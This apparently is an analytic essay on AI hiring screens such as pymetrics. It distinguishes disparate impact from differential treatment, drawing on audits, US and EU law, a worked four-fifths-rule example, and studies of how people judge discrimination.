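Several commenters asked whether pymetrics' software had access to applicants' race. It didn't, and vendors often treat this as proof that a tool doesn't discriminate. That conclusion follows only if none of the tool's inputs act as a proxy for race and using race is the only way to discriminate.

The second premise is a claim about what a word means, and US employment law has not accepted it since *Griggs*, where Duke Power's aptitude tests did not use race as an input either.

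An auditor can check the first premise by trying to predict applicants' race from whatever the screen reads. A gap in pass rates that isn't due to chance proves that those inputs contain some information about race, because otherwise each racial group would send in the same mix of applications and pass at the same rate.

This does not prove that pymetrics' models used gameplay as a substitute for race. As with the forklift license, the auditor would still have to check whether the gameplay that the models score highly predicts good work among people of the same race.

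### A null paired test, so no group is disadvantaged

Suppose a careful paired test shows that changing the name on a résumé never changes the result. An employer who concludes from this that no group is at a disadvantage is assuming that real applicants from each group send in equally strong résumés, by the screen's standards.

Lerner's article gives good reason to doubt this. Besides reanalyzing Bloomberg's data, Lerner had GPT-4 rate the coding ability of several thousand engineers from their LinkedIn profiles, then compared the ratings with the engineers' performance in technical interviews. GPT-4 consistently overrated people from top schools and underrated the others. A model with a preference like this could show no bias at all in a name test and still produce a gap between groups.

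For example, suppose that 30% of group A's applicants and 10% of group B's went to a top school. The screen passes 80% of those who did and 20% of those who didn't, whatever their names:

- A's pass rate = (30% × 80%) + (70% × 20%) = 38%
- B's pass rate = (10% × 80%) + (90% × 20%) = 26%

The impact ratio is 0.68, well below the four-fifths threshold. The employer would need the pass rates of its actual applicants to find this gap, and evidence that the school predicts good work to defend it. Judging by Lerner's data, the school seems mostly not to predict good work.

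### A passed audit, so the tool is fair

In research that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues later studied pymetrics' records and still found adverse impact at dozens of real positions.

Both findings can be right. The reviewers checked how pymetrics built seven models, while the later study examined who passed the screens for hundreds of positions, which used many more models. Anyone who concludes from the review that pymetrics' screens were fair has to assume that those seven models represented the rest, and that a model balanced in training stays balanced when real people apply.

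Even then, the audit would support only one meaning of "fair". Rule 2 would pass any audit of pass rates but fail a paired test, and Rule 1 would do the opposite. An employer that wants to call its screen fair without qualification would need pass rates for the job and cutoff it uses, a paired test of the current version, and a study of whether the people who pass do better work. It would have to repeat much of this whenever the vendor changed the model.

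### Where the confusion comes from

Public arguments slide from one to the other partly because people use the same words for both. Jurafsky told Stanford University that many earlier studies had found "racial bias in hiring" by people, and that it was surprising to find game-based software still biased. Much of the best-known earlier research used matched résumés, so "bias" meant a response to the applicant's name, while for pymetrics it meant a gap in pass rates. "Fair" also has two meanings. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses it for algorithms that ignore people's group, while other researchers use it for algorithms that pass every group at the same rate.

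The law encourages the confusion by using the word "discrimination" for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) explains that the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection covers only disparate treatment, while some civil rights statutes also cover disparate impact. Title VII is one of them. A headline saying that Workday faces a discrimination lawsuit is accurate, but it omits that the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination by race and age and let the claims about unequal effects continue.

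Courts also infer differential treatment from unequal outcomes. In *Teamsters*, the Supreme Court treated a large gap in who got the best driving jobs as a sign of intentional discrimination. But the Court also had testimony about specific incidents, and no better explanation for the gap. In public debate, people tend to draw the same inference from a gap alone.

Another cause is that most studies answer only one of the two questions. Researchers with an employer's records can measure a gap between groups but usually can't explain it, while those who test the software with made-up résumés can't measure the gap among real applicants. Journalists and readers want to know whether the software discriminates, so they are tempted to treat whichever study they have as a complete answer.

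Each political side also benefits from a different definition of discrimination. Gaps between groups are easier to find than differential treatment, because outsiders can seldom test a vendor's finished product. People who want stricter rules for hiring software therefore benefit if a gap counts as discrimination, and people who want lighter rules benefit if only differential treatment does. Both sides could easily switch definitions if the evidence changed. Most of the recent language models in Gao and colleagues' audit slightly favored Black-coded names. Someone who dismissed the pymetrics gaps for lack of a paired test could call this discrimination against white applicants. Someone who thought those gaps were enough to show discrimination could answer that these models easily satisfy the four-fifths rule.

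### How people judge intent and outcomes

*The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination* (Swim, Scott and colleagues, 2003) reports four experiments in which people were more likely to call an act discriminatory if it was intentional. When the intent was unclear, the harm done affected how people judged the act, which in turn affected how they judged the person who did it. An observer who starts with a bad outcome can therefore end up judging whether someone is prejudiced.

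Popat, Amemiya and colleagues (2024), in *The Hair Club for Boys*, tested a rule that resembles a hiring requirement with adverse impact. In one experiment, 149 adults read about a school club that admits only children with short hair, which keeps out most or all of the girls. Most suspected that the rule was really about boys. Those who heard a good reason for the rule rated it about 0.9 points more acceptable on a six-point scale, and fewer of them suspected a hidden purpose. Even a circular reason, roughly "because I make the rules", reduced suspicion in that experiment, but not reliably when the researchers repeated the study with a rule that kept out boys.

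More politically conservative adults were also more accepting of the short-hair rule, but conservatism made no detectable difference when the club admitted only children with long hair.

People can also see discrimination where pass rates are equal. In *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, Hsee and Li (2022) told 448 Americans about a school principal who hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs. Women were 20% of the applicants and 20% of those hired, and the men and women were equally qualified. Both groups had a pass rate of 50%, so the impact ratio was 1. Participants who learned what share of the people hired were women thought, on average, that the principal had discriminated against women, while those who learned what share of the people rejected were women thought he had discriminated against men.

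The two versions contain the same information. When Hsee and Li asked another sample what the ideal share of women would be, the typical answer was half, both among the people hired and among those rejected. This suggests that many people judge fairness by whether the group they are shown is evenly split, rather than by pass rates or treatment. A company that reports only the share of women among its new hires encourages this mistake.

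*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022) reports that people were less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a person, because they attributed less prejudice to the algorithm. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. This gives campaigners a reason to describe a gap in pass rates as if the software had rejected people because of their race, since an unexplained statistical difference may not move anyone.

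More information may not help much. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports a hiring experiment with 716 people in which explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no detectable effect on participants' views.

People also define discrimination differently. *Definitional boundaries of discrimination* (2022) found that members of racial majorities were more likely than members of minorities to use a narrow definition of racism. So two people who agree on every fact about a hiring screen can still disagree about whether it discriminates.

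These experiments make it plausible that people infer motives from outcomes, but they are indirect evidence about AI hiring. None of them appears to have tested the confusion directly by showing people a report of unequal pass rates and asking whether the software would treat the same application differently under another name.

### The case for the wider usage

Someone can call the pymetrics gaps discrimination without confusing disparate impact with differential treatment. Under British and EU law, unjustified gaps of this kind are "indirect discrimination". The US Uniform Guidelines treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or one of a few exceptions applies. Bohren and colleagues count a gap between equally qualified people as discrimination even if it arises entirely through features such as work history. The Hacker News commenter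 who wanted to reserve the word for differential treatment was proposing a narrower meaning than many lawyers and economists use.

There is also a moral argument for the wider meaning. *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?* (2025) explains that philosophers disagree about whether discrimination is wrong because it disrespects people or because it harms them. If harm is what makes it wrong, a useless test that keeps Black applicants out of work is wrong for much the same reason as a recruiter rejecting them for their race. Someone who failed Duke Power's aptitude test would find little comfort in knowing that a white worker with the same score would have failed too. Without a word for this complaint, people could easily ignore it.

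But none of these wider meanings covers gaps that the employer can justify or that reflect real differences in qualifications. The pymetrics study could not establish whether its gaps were of this kind, because it had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or the models' validity.

"Potentially discriminatory" would have been accurate in the announcement, and so would the paper's own term, "adverse impact." The best argument for the announcement's wording is that the US guidelines put the burden on the employer, so a screen with adverse impact counts as discriminatory until someone validates it. However, pymetrics or its clients may have had validation evidence that the researchers never saw.

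Using the word in the wider sense also limits what a speaker can conclude. One Hacker News commenter, discussing the pymetrics results, appealed to people's right to be treated the same as an equally qualified person with a different skin color. That right matters, but a gap in pass rates doesn't show that anyone violated it. The gap also doesn't imply that hiding applicants' race would help, since pymetrics' models never received that information.
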